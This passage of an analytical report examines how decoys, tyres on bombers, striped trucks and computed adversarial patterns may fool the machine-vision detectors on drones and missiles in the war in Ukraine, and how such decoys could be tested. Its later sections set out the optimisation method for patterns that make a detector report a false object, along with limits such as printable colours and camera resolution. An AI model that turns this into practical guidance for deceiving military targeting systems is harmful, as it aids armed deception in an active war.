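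The printed parts look right from only one viewpoint, though. As a drone flies around a real vehicle, a wheel narrows from a circle to an ellipse, and the wheel arch hides a changing amount of it. A wheel printed on a flat panel narrows too, but the arch always covers the same part of it. The printed shading also shows the sunlight at the time of the photograph. Euromaidan Press calls the decoys "lifelike cut-outs", which doesn't make clear whether a printed Challenger is a closed box or a few standing panels. A box would work from many more directions.

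The BBC reports that Rusbal, a Russian maker, sells two-dimensional decoys meant to mislead reconnaissance from the air or from space. Viewed at an oblique angle, a flat decoy appears shorter than the vehicle it imitates. For example, suppose a truck is 7 m long, 2.5 m wide and 3 m high, and a camera faces its long side and looks down at an angle φ below the horizontal. A sheet on the ground, 2.5 m wide, appears 2.5 × sin φ metres tall in the image, and an upright panel 3 m high appears 3 × cos φ metres tall. The truck's apparent height is the sum of the two because both its roof and its side are visible.

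| Camera angle φ | Real truck | Sheet on the ground | Upright panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (directly overhead) | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 0 m |
| 60° | 3.7 m | 2.2 m | 1.5 m |
| 45° | 3.9 m | 1.8 m | 2.1 m |
| 20° | 3.7 m | 0.9 m | 2.8 m |

From directly overhead, the sheet has the right outline, but at 20 degrees it appears as a strip eight times as long as it is tall. At 500 m that strip would be about 6 pixels tall, compared with 26 for the truck. The upright panel looks reasonable from a low angle but vanishes from above. It also vanishes when the drone views it edge-on, a position from which a real truck would show its front.

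A sheet casts no shadow either. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a truck 3 m high casts a shadow about 5 m long, which can be the most visible thing in an overhead picture. A maker can print a shadow on the sheet, but real shadows nearby turn an average of 15 degrees an hour, so the printed one soon points the wrong way.

A flat decoy on the ground is therefore suited to deceiving a satellite or a reconnaissance drone that looks almost straight down. A strike drone searching along a road at a shallow angle would probably never detect it as a target. If the drone found the decoy from above and then dived steeply, the outline would stay correct throughout. A long, shallow approach would distort the outline frame by frame, and the tracking software might drop it.

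### Inflatables and Inflatech's "granularity"

Inflatable decoys are very light and have a complete three-dimensional shape. Fiorenza (2023), reporting for Janes from a Czech arms fair in May 2023, described an inflatable Leopard 2A4 tank by the Czech company Inflatech that weighs 44 kg and takes two people ten minutes to set up. The company gave unusual figures for its granularity: 0.2 m optical, 0.6 m thermal and 4 m electronic. It also claimed that the decoy looks real to an RQ-20, a small American reconnaissance drone, from about 1,500 m.

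Inflatech's figures came without a definition of granularity. The term most naturally means the size of the smallest detail the decoy reproduces for each kind of sensor. If so, the visible surface is accurate down to features of about 20 cm, such as hatches and road wheels, while smaller fittings are missing or only approximate. The heat pattern is correct in patches of 60 cm, enough to separate a warm engine deck from a cooler turret. The electronic figure, presumably for radar, would divide the tank into only two or three blocks.

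For a camera with the first section's 30-degree view, one pixel covers 20 cm of ground at about 720 m. Beyond that distance the camera can't resolve the details that the decoy lacks. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels, that distance falls to about 240 m. At 1,500 m a pixel of the full frame covers 42 cm, so Inflatech's optical figure is plausible for an unmagnified image. A zoom lens would expose the missing details from much farther away.

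Besides resolution, sagging and wrinkling fabric is a problem. A wrinkled hull might confuse a network as the saw-toothed silhouettes did, though less severely. Cold weather made older rubber inflatables shrink and go limp, according to The Wall Street Journal, which is one reason Inflatech uses synthetic silk. A detector might therefore score the same decoy differently in warm and cold weather.

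According to Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*, a drone operator can spot a fake relatively easily. Viktor Talanov, who designs inflatables, argues in Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* that spotting one can still help the defender, because it makes the operator doubt the next target, especially if troops keep moving the decoys. This benefit doesn't apply to a detector, because rejecting one fake tank doesn't change the score it gives the next vehicle.

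*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports, citing the trade-data firm Import Genius, that Russia has imported about 110 million euros' worth of inflatable mock-ups of aircraft, tanks, artillery and other equipment, mostly from China. Their customs code suggests that they are made of plastic sheeting rather than steel. Some also imitate heat and radio emissions. Brüggmann describes them as bait for Ukrainian reconnaissance drones, so images of them would reach both human analysts and software.

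### Decoys on wheels

A decoy that never moves looks suspicious after a few days. The Kyiv company TEMERLAND is developing "active dummies", tank-shaped frames mounted on civilian trucks that an operator can reposition by remote control. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine's decoy tanks trick Russian forces* describes these dummies and mentions inflatables with motorised turrets.

Whether movement helps a decoy depends on the software. An ordinary detector processes each frame separately, so it does not register movement. Driving the decoy may even lower its detection scores, because turning exposes its less convincing sides. The truck's wheels could also show below the tank's hull, where tracks should be, and the detector might report a truck. On a supply road, a truck would still attract an attack.

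Movement matters more to a person, or to software that looks for changes between frames before running a detector. Drones have also become better at pursuing moving vehicles, which the technology struggled to do in 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes trials in 2026 of modules that automatically guide drones to moving ground targets. The ministry says that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance has risen tenfold since the start of the year. It doesn't give the starting number, but a moving decoy is now more likely to draw an attack than a year ago.

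### Reports of testing and tuning

No maker, military unit or ministry seems to have published a test that names a detector and gives its scores on images of a decoy. No maker appears to have described changing a decoy's shape or surface because of such scores either. Armies have good reason to keep this work secret, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody does it. The tools are available. *Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection*, by Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues at Kyiv's Taras Shevchenko University, compares three well-known detectors on military objects in drone video to choose the best one for new software. Anyone with a similar set-up could add pictures of a plywood howitzer in an afternoon.

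The nearest thing to a public recommendation is in *Why camouflage designers can’t ignore AI*, which the Swedish arms company Saab published in August 2026. It draws on an interview with Alexander Schwegmann of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute of Optronics, who urges manufacturers to check their designs against detection algorithms. The article predicts that poor decoys will become less effective as AI systems learn what gives them away, while "data-driven" decoys that copy the specific features a network has learned could become more valuable. Zebra stripes on Russian trucks have the opposite purpose of hiding features the network expects, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Saab names no decoy, detector or score, and because it sells camouflage, it gains if armies decide that their old nets are obsolete.

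Inflatech's marketing makes an even broader claim, that its decoys influence every stage of an attack, from detection to final engagement, by presenting convincing optical, thermal and radar signatures. This would include attacks in which software performs the detection, but only the company's word supports the claim. The decoys have at least been used in exercises with people. CzechTrade's *The Czech company leads the high-end military decoy market* (2024) mentions training in which pilots have to identify objects on the ground.

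Édouard Maurin is more careful than most sellers of decoys. He served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that use firmware to replicate "tactical signatures". In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an essay from October 2026, Maurin (2026) argues that armies should now try to deceive the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander.

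The essay's evidence is a faked radio call in which Maurin pretended to be in a trench whose status was uncertain and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check it. From this the Ukrainians learned that the Russians already held the position. Maurin acknowledges that the call deceived people listening to a radio, and describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result".

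Maurin proposes two hypotheses. The first is that a new imitation may succeed during a "window of first exposure", before the enemy has confirmed examples to train on. The second is that even a decoy the classifier rejects will use up some of an analyst's attention or the system's processing capacity. The second looks weak for a drone's on-board detector, which does nearly the same work whatever the frame contains. It makes more sense for a central system that passes doubtful objects to people.

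Battlefield results are no clearer. By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five of Ukraine's Patriot air-defence systems. They claimed as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. The Modern War Institute takes this as a sign that decoys work. It could be right, but officials also exaggerate, and a "system" in a Russian statement may be a single launcher, of which a battery has several. The claims also don't show whether software was used to identify the targets.

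Some new decoys are clearly meant to deceive people. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy rocket launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found near real equipment. When a Russian gun fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the source, and the brigade says the Russians want them to find the dummy first and stop looking. This depends on the crew believing the search is over, since a detector that marks every object in the frame does not stop after the first.

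### The mannequins of November 2026

News reports did present one set of decoys as a response to machine vision. On 8 November 2026, photographs and videos appeared of fake positions along roads in Russian-occupied Ukraine. The positions imitated mobile fire teams, the small crews that shoot at drones from vehicles. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) describes old, broken-down cars with uniformed mannequins and machine guns pointing at the sky.

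The pictures show that such positions exist. The pro-war Russian channel that DonPress credits with the pictures captioned them as mock-ups for distracting Ukrainian kamikaze drones. The caption doesn't mention neural networks, and it would apply equally well to a drone with a human pilot.

The claim that Russia was using mannequins to deceive machine vision came from Ukrainian commentators. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+ said this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". DonPress also wrote "probably", and added that Ukrainian drones had learned to recognise the silhouettes of fire teams, but didn't say how it knew. The Polish site Geekweek included the "probably" in *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony*. The Ukrainian agency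 УНН left it out and stated as fact in its headline that the Russians were setting out mannequins to deceive drones that use AI.

The pictures are also consistent with other motives. DonPress suggests that Russia is short of soldiers, and that units may send such photographs to their commanders as proof that the road is protected. Geekweek points out that dummies can make a stretch of road look more heavily defended than it is, and that reports of similar dummies date from 2024, when few drones could choose their own targets. A convincing dummy fire team might also protect the road by persuading a Ukrainian pilot to fly another route, whereas a lure is meant to attract drones.

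Some circumstances support the machine-vision explanation. Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on Russian supply routes in spring 2026, Russia responded with more fire teams, and in May Ukrainian military intelligence began hitting the teams too. Some of the drones on those routes can recognise targets, so a crew that wanted to protect real fire teams would have reason to consider software, though this crew may not have done so.

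At 500 m, a detector might report a parked car as a vehicle with or without the mannequins, because they would appear much smaller than the car. With the first section's camera, a standing figure 1.8 m tall spans about 13 pixels from the side, and 4 after the software shrinks the frame. From steeply above, its head and shoulders span about 4 pixels before shrinking and 1 after. A car 4.5 m long spans 32 pixels before and 11 after. The Fourth Law's test team did not list soldiers among the things its network recognises.

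The figures may help deceive a network at close range, particularly if it has learned "fire team" as a separate class. They should matter most to an operator, who knows that a manned gun is worth a drone and an abandoned car isn't. Neither Militarnyi nor DonPress reports that any drone attacked one of the positions.

### What a sound test would need

Above all, a test needs real vehicles as controls, because a decoy's detection rate is almost meaningless without the rate for the real vehicle. Suppose a detector reports a howitzer in 60% of frames showing a decoy. The decoy is nearly perfect if the detector reports a real howitzer in 62% of frames taken from the same places in the same weather, but poor if it reports the real one in 95%.

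Two more controls would help explain the result. One is the same position with its nets, ruts and crates but no decoy, which shows how much the detector responds to the surroundings. The other is a plain box or farm trailer of similar size. If either scores as well as the decoy, the detailed barrel and wheels made no difference, at least for that detector.

The test should use several detectors, because detectors differ in design and training data. Bychkov and colleagues' three are a sensible start. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them, while SSD and YOLO do both in one pass. At least one detector should be small enough to run on a drone's on-board computer. Ideally, the testers would also train the same design on two sets of images, because training data had a large effect in the laboratory.

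Conditions need to vary just as widely. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), a study of patterns for hiding vehicles, Van Etten criticizes most earlier tests for using fairly uniform images and a single class of object. Van Etten instead used drone pictures with widely varying viewpoints and object sizes, and four classes: cars, vans, trucks and buses. The patches often fooled the detectors, but they were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide. A decoy test could similarly check whether a second network can learn to distinguish decoys from real vehicles.

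Testing a decoy at three camera heights, from eight compass directions and in four kinds of weather or light gives 96 combinations. Each flight towards the decoy covers the range from far to near. Rain, snow and low sun are worth including because they affect fabric, foam and steel differently. A decoy that has stood outside for two weeks is also worth testing.

The testers should set the threshold before the flights, using separate pictures of real vehicles, so that they can't pick one that favors the decoy. They should count a detection only if the label is right, and record whether it lasts long enough for the tracking software to report a target. A decoy that scores well in 60% of frames, scattered at random, may do worse than one that scores well in every frame of the last 40% of the approach.

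Counting frames can make a small test look large. A ten-second approach at 30 frames per second yields 300 pictures, but they are nearly identical and count for little more than one observation. With 30 flights and a true success rate of 60%, chance alone can shift the measured rate by about 18 percentage points either way. Flying each of the 96 combinations three times, or 288 flights per object, reduces that to about 6 points. Reliably distinguishing 60% from 65% would take roughly 1,500 flights per object.

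A maker might respond to a decoy's poor score by thickening the barrel or repainting the wheels, then retesting until the score improves. The maker then needs to test the final version on a detector that wasn't used to guide those changes, because they may only exploit peculiarities of the first detector.

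## Tyres on Russian bombers, striped trucks and marines in a box

Decoy makers have published no test like that, but attempts to keep software from recognising real targets offer some clues. Russian crews have laid tyres on bombers and painted stripes on trucks, and US Marines once hid from a detector under a cardboard box. If such a trick works, it removes something the software relied on, which a decoy would probably have to supply.

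### Tyres on the wings

Satellite pictures of Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 km from the Ukrainian border, showed tyres on at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*. The tyres lay in various patterns along the top of the fuselage and, on some of the Tu-95s, along the wings. The first pictures, from late August 2023, showed that something covered some of the bombers but were too coarse to reveal what it was.

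The War Zone thought the tyres were most likely meant to confuse missiles, mainly because Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. Ukraine first used it that way on 23 August, against an air-defence system in Crimea. A Ukrainian official told the outlet that the missile flies to a set location by satellite navigation, then uses an infrared seeker (the camera and software in its nose) to look for a target resembling a stored picture. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match.

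Others suggested that the tyres were makeshift armour, but Ukrainian drones had attacked Engels-2 repeatedly before the summer of 2023 and nobody had put out tyres. The Neptune explanation also has a weakness, because the missile's claimed range of about 400 km was too short to reach the base without modification. If the tyres were meant to counter it, the crews were preparing for a threat that had yet to arrive. The War Zone left other explanations open and described the tyres' effectiveness as unknown. Crews must also remove the tyres before each flight, and the rubber would feed a fire.

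An image-matching seeker works differently from a trained detector. It slides its stored picture across the live view and calculates at each position how well the two agree. The details of the Neptune's software are not public, but a common measure is:

match = Σ(s − s̄)(v − v̄) ÷ √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(v − v̄)²)

Here s is the brightness of a pixel in the stored picture, v is the brightness of the pixel beneath it in the live view, and s̄ and v̄ are the averages. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated pictures. Suppose a bright aircraft fills half of the stored picture and dark concrete fills the rest. If tyres make 40% of the aircraft look as dark as the concrete, the score falls from 1 to about 0.65, and a seeker with a minimum of 0.7 would abort. In infrared, the tyres probably stand out from the metal for much of the day, because thick rubber heats and cools more slowly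 than thin aluminium.

A detector has no stored picture of the target, so it should tolerate a shadow or a new angle that would stop a matching seeker from recognising it. Tyres may still mislead a detector because they break up the long edges of the wings and add a lumpy texture that no aircraft in the training data had. To counter the tyres, the users of a matching seeker can load a newer picture, although it will go out of date if the crews rearrange the tyres after the next flight. The developers of a detector have to gather and label many examples of tyre-covered aircraft.

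### What Schuyler Moore said

Schuyler Moore was chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, when she spoke at a public discussion on 13 September 2024 (transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). She argued that soldiers should be able to retrain image-recognition models themselves when an enemy changes the look of its equipment. Her "classic unclassified example" was searching for a plane in a picture taken from above. If there are tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

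The same day, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented this as American confirmation of its theory, which goes well beyond the transcript. Moore did not mention Russia or missiles in the example, and the models under discussion were for sorting through large amounts of imagery. Her remark supports the idea that tyres can make trained models miss an aircraft, but it isn't evidence of why Russian crews laid them out or how a seeker with a stored picture would respond.

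Moore gave no figures, even for trained models. "A lot" could mean most of the models her command had tried or a few she had heard about. She called the example classic and unclassified, which suggests it was already in circulation, so she may have been drawing partly on press coverage. The trial she went on to describe wasn't designed to settle the matter either. Five companies were to hand their models to five groups of users, who would mainly grade how easy the models were to use.

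Later reports worded the remark even more strongly. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) credits Moore with saying that the tyres are meant to confuse AI targeting software, not to shield the aircraft from impact.

The footage comes from 1 June 2025, when Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with small drones launched from containers it had smuggled into Russia. SSU's *June 1, 2025*, an account by the Ukrainian security service that ran the operation, reports that it used 117 drones and destroyed 41 aircraft, though independent checks have not confirmed the aircraft figure. Many of the aircraft in the videos have tyres on their wings. Two clips show drones landing on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance aircraft, one covered with tyres and the other with what look like sandbags.

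The footage doesn't prove that the tyres failed. hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft* reports that the drones combined software with manual control, and tyres won't stop a pilot who can see a bomber from recognising it. The security service also chose which clips to release, so the videos don't show how often drones missed.

UNITED24 Media's *Inside Ukraine’s AI Drone Strike That Cost Russia $7 Billion* reports that the Ukrainians trained the software in Poltava, a city with a museum of long-range bombers. If the museum's aircraft were bare, tyre-covered bombers differed from the training data in the way Moore described. But the A-50's dome, which is 9 m wide, had no tyres on it. Seen from 200 m through a 90-degree lens, the dome spans about 43 pixels, which may be enough to identify the aircraft whatever is on the wings.

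### Stripes and swirls

By late spring 2026, Ukraine's Hornet drones had destroyed dozens of trucks, fuel tankers and other vehicles on the highways to Crimea, according to Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines*. Around the end of May, photographs of oddly painted Russian trucks began to appear on social media. Newdick distinguishes two patterns on the Ural and KAMAZ trucks pictured, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the truck's outside, including the wheels and tyres. White paint seems to lie over the usual dark green, perhaps with some black added.

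The press called this "dazzle" paint, after the scheme the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. The comparison is a little misleading. Wilkinson's patterns made it harder for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's range and course. Defense Express objected that recognition software doesn't depend on those measurements, according to a summary of its report in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. The naval record is therefore not good evidence for the paint, which could still work on a network in some other way.

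*Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, consults outside specialists and presents the paint as potentially effective but short-lived. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* gives more of the reasoning. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, said that networks learn to associate shape, texture, markings and colour with each type of target. Russian vehicles tend to share the same paint and markings, so networks learn these too. An unfamiliar high-contrast pattern may reduce their accuracy.

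Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly argued that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he adds that the developers would have to retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern.

Both explanations fit the laboratory results. Stripes that run across a wheel arch or the edge of a cab door break up the short, crisp edges that older and smaller networks seem to depend on. They also add strong edges where a truck has none. But neither De Cubber nor Humphreys cites scores from running a detector on the photographs. By their argument, the stripes would probably lower a detector's confidence, but they haven't shown whether the score for a truck would fall below the detection threshold.

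Newdick supposes that the paint is meant to work while a drone is searching for targets by itself, not during the final dive. But a searching drone is often far away, where stripes are hardest to see. With the first section's 30-degree camera, even stripes 50 cm wide blur together beyond about 1,800 m, or 600 m once the software has shrunk the frame. The paint then changes only the truck's overall shade, which may help or hurt depending on the road behind it. Software that cuts the frame into full-resolution tiles would keep the stripes visible from farther away, so it could be easier to confuse at long range.

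### Objections to the paint

The most obvious objection is that people notice striped trucks more easily than green ones. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. According to Euromaidan Press, a Hornet's operator can confirm or change a target proposed by the on-board software. Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence innovation platform, says that a human always authorises the strike. An operator watching the video can spot a striped truck that the software has missed. But one operator can supervise several Hornets at once, which leaves less time to look for such trucks.

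Once a drone has locked on, the paint may even help it track the truck, because a bold pattern unlike anything nearby is easier to follow than plain green.

Developers could also train a detector to look for the stripes. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so the detector could treat any striped vehicle as hostile by default. This would be very useful to an attacker on a highway that civilian trucks also use, where the hard part is often telling military trucks from civilian ones. But a detector that has learned to treat stripes as proof of a military truck should also respond to stripes on a dummy, which would make it easier to fool with decoys.

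The paint may also have no effect on infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, according to Newdick. In sunshine, though, dark stripes absorb more heat than white ones and can become warmer, so a faint pattern may appear in a thermal image. Defense Express therefore slightly overstates the case when it says thermal sensors would be unaffected. France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, as saying that the outcome depends partly on how a drone combines its daylight and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature. No report has said what kind of paint the Russians used.

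Ukrainian drone operators dismissed the stripes as a visual trick with no real influence on the fighting, and joked that they would hit ostriches and rhinos too, according to ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), a Slovak television report. An officer named Kolesnyk told UNITED24 Media that the paint would not stop Ukrainian forces from burning the trucks. These soldiers had an interest in sounding confident, and their predictions mostly concern drones piloted by people, against which nobody had expected the paint to do much.

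As of December 2026, neither side seems to have published a count of strikes on painted trucks or any detector's results on them. A video of a burning striped truck would not show whether the paint works, because Ukraine releases footage of hits and rarely of trucks that its drones passed over. It would be more useful to compare how often painted and plain trucks were hit per journey on the same road in the same weeks. Even that would not separate the paint's effect on software from its effect on operators, unless the Ukrainians also recorded whether software or an operator found each truck.

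### Eight Marines and a robot

The third case is older and involves people instead of vehicles. Squad X, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave infantry squads sensors and robots to warn them of what was nearby. Phil Root, an Army officer whom DARPA (2018) names as the programme's manager, later described this case to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts it.

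The engineers wanted a system that could identify people approaching a squad in a town. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, Root turned the test into a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. The robot stood in the middle of a roundabout, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Eight Marines tried, and it detected none of them.

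Two of the marines somersaulted for 300 m. Two more crept up under a cardboard box, giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it, with his smile showing. Neither account describes how the other three did it.

Scharre argues that the network failed because it had learned to detect people walking and little else. This fits the somersaults best, because the Marines' bodies were in full view and only their posture and movement were unusual. The box is weaker evidence because it hid most or all of what makes a person recognisable, so the network was arguably correct to detect no person in the image. A human guard would have been suspicious because boxes don't normally cross a road by themselves, but that takes knowledge of how boxes behave as well as an ability to recognise people.

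All of this rests on one man's recollection, and the published accounts omit most of what a test report would include. They don't identify the network or give its threshold, and they don't report how often it detected Marines who simply walked up on the seventh day, which is the most important control. If it missed half of those as well, the tricks explain less than they seem to. The sample is also small. Even if all eight Marines had used the same trick independently, a system that detected 31% of such attempts would still miss all eight about one time in twenty. But somersaulting 300 m takes minutes, and the camera would have recorded thousands of frames in that time, so the network must have missed those two Marines very consistently.

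DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a field test with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California. This makes the setting believable, though the game may have happened at another time. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023. The result is now better evidence about narrow training data than about current detectors.

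### Supplying what the tricks removed

A successful trick shows at most that a network needed a certain feature to recognise the target, not that the feature is enough by itself. A decoy has to provide enough features for the network to recognise it as the target. For instance, a network may need bare wings to recognise a bomber, but it might not mistake a pair of bare wings on the ground for one.

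A seeker with a stored picture checks for little except agreement with that picture, so a decoy aircraft mainly needs the right size, heading and pattern of light and dark. It also has to lie near the spot to which satellite navigation takes the missile. The War Zone reported in 2024 that Russia had painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside a real Tu-95 covered with tyres. The two measures could work together, with the tyres making the real aircraft a worse match for the stored picture and the painted outline offering a better one. But the painted aircraft has the weaknesses of any flat decoy and may not show up in infrared.

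A decoy bomber meant for a trained detector should start with clean wing edges and a plain upper surface. But if the enemy retrains the detector on pictures of the real fleet, where many aircraft now have tyres on top, a bare decoy could look less realistic than one with tyres. Tyres would also hide a crudely made wing from a human analyst.

The striped trucks suggest that surface colour matters more than a designer relying on outline would assume. If De Cubber is right that a Russian truck's usual paint is one of the cues, a dummy truck needs that paint as well as the right shape. Its wheels and cab edges should be unbroken for the same reason. Nobody can say how much the colour adds without measurements, but matching it costs very little.

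Painting stripes on real trucks could also increase the share of strikes that hit plain decoys. In the first section's example, the detector reports 14 real trucks and 7 green decoys, so one strike in three would hit a decoy. If paint halved the detections of real trucks to 7, the share would rise to one in two. An operator checking the video would probably spoil the effect by choosing the striped trucks.

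A dummy soldier's posture may matter as much as its uniform. Root told Scharre that a walking person looks different from a standing one, and that a person with a weapon looks different again. A detector trained on walking people might therefore ignore a mannequin standing beside a car, however good its clothes. The machine guns at the Russian mock positions of November 2026 could help, since at least some military software reportedly uses weapons to recognise soldiers. But drone footage from the front shows soldiers running, crouching and lying flat too, and a designer who doesn't know which of these poses the enemy labelled can only guess which is best.

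## Patterns computed to make a detector report a false object

The crews who put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks had to guess what would confuse a network, but someone with a copy of the network can calculate it. A computed pattern, which researchers usually call an adversarial pattern, is a surface design that a computer finds by making small changes and keeping those that move the network's output in the desired direction. Most computed patterns hide something, but a creation attack makes a detector report an object that isn't there. In principle, a computed pattern could make a detector score a dummy truck higher than it would with army paint, and perhaps even higher than a real truck.

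### How the calculation works

Computing a pattern is the reverse of training: the network stays fixed and the computer adjusts the picture. The computer pastes a pattern of arbitrary colours into a scene and runs the detector. Because the network is a long chain of ordinary arithmetic, the computer can work out whether a little more red, green or blue at each point of the pattern would raise the score for "truck". It shifts every point slightly in the direction that raises the score, then repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

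Researchers don't agree on why networks are so easy to fool. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, gives one explanation. A network adds up many weighted inputs, so changes that hardly matter individually can all push the total in the same direction. In the survey's example, shifting every input by 0.5 raises the probability of a class from 12% to 82%. Networks are probably also easier to fool because they rely on texture and local parts, which a flat pattern can supply.

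A pattern computed for a single picture tends to fail once the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over many simulated views. Applied to a decoy, the objective is:

p* = arg max E[ s( R(p, v, d, l, b) ) ], with p restricted to printable colours

Here p is the pattern on the decoy's surface, and R is the camera's image of the pattern from viewpoint v, at distance d, in lighting l and against background b. s is the confidence score for the wanted class, E is the average over those conditions, and p* is the pattern with the highest average score.

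Suppose one pattern scores 0.95 from the front but 0.05 from the rear and each side, while another scores 0.6 from all four directions. Their averages are 0.275 and 0.6, so maximising the average selects the second pattern. That pattern also stays above a threshold of 0.5 as a drone circles. Athalye and colleagues instead maximised the average logarithm of the probability, which penalises near-zero scores more heavily.

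To hide an object, the computer uses the same procedure but looks for the pattern with the lowest average score. For instance, Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimised the highest score a detector gave any object in an aerial picture. Their calculation also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring points.

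Such penalties usually use a generic list of printable colours. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and limited the pattern to the colours their printer had produced. Athalye and colleagues treated colour error as another varying condition, like lighting. Without such precautions, a pattern can lose most of its effect when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patterns computed on screen with a standard method and then printed lowered one detector's average confidence only from 0.96 to 0.88.

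The camera's resolution also limits the pattern's detail. Shrestha and colleagues' pattern had 256 points across 2 m, but each pixel of their simulated aerial image covered 5.6 cm, or about seven of those points. They therefore blurred the pattern during the calculation so that it wouldn't depend on detail the camera couldn't record. With the first section's camera, the side of a 7 m truck at 300 m is about 28 by 12 pixels after the software shrinks the frame, which leaves room for at most 336 coloured squares. At 1,000 m there is room for about 30, which is too few for much of a pattern.

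### A toaster, a turtle and false stop signs

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a sticker that made classifiers label a picture "toaster" whatever else was in it. They optimised it against five networks at once, pasting it into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. When they photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, the network VGG16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the printed sticker to the table, it classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

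As a control, they also pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the networks far less often than a sticker of the same size. But this comparison is a harder test for imitation than a battlefield detector would be. A classifier gives the whole picture one label, so whatever was pasted in had to outweigh the banana. A detector can report a banana and a toaster side by side, so an ordinary picture of a toaster might work well against it.

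The researchers advised keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. It had some effect on a phone app whose network they had not used to compute the pattern, but only when the sticker filled a large part of the image.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with surface patterns computed to make a classifier label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object from many directions. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else in 31 and a baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

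Many of the misses were close, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. A near miss might be enough for a decoy, since an attacker who wants a tank may also strike an armoured vehicle. The tests show that one surface can mislead a network from nearly all sides, which a printed panel can't do. However, the simulated camera's farthest distance was at most 1.2 times its nearest, while a drone that closes from 1,000 m to 100 m covers a tenfold range. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires bolder changes to the surface, and they offer no guarantee outside the range they chose.

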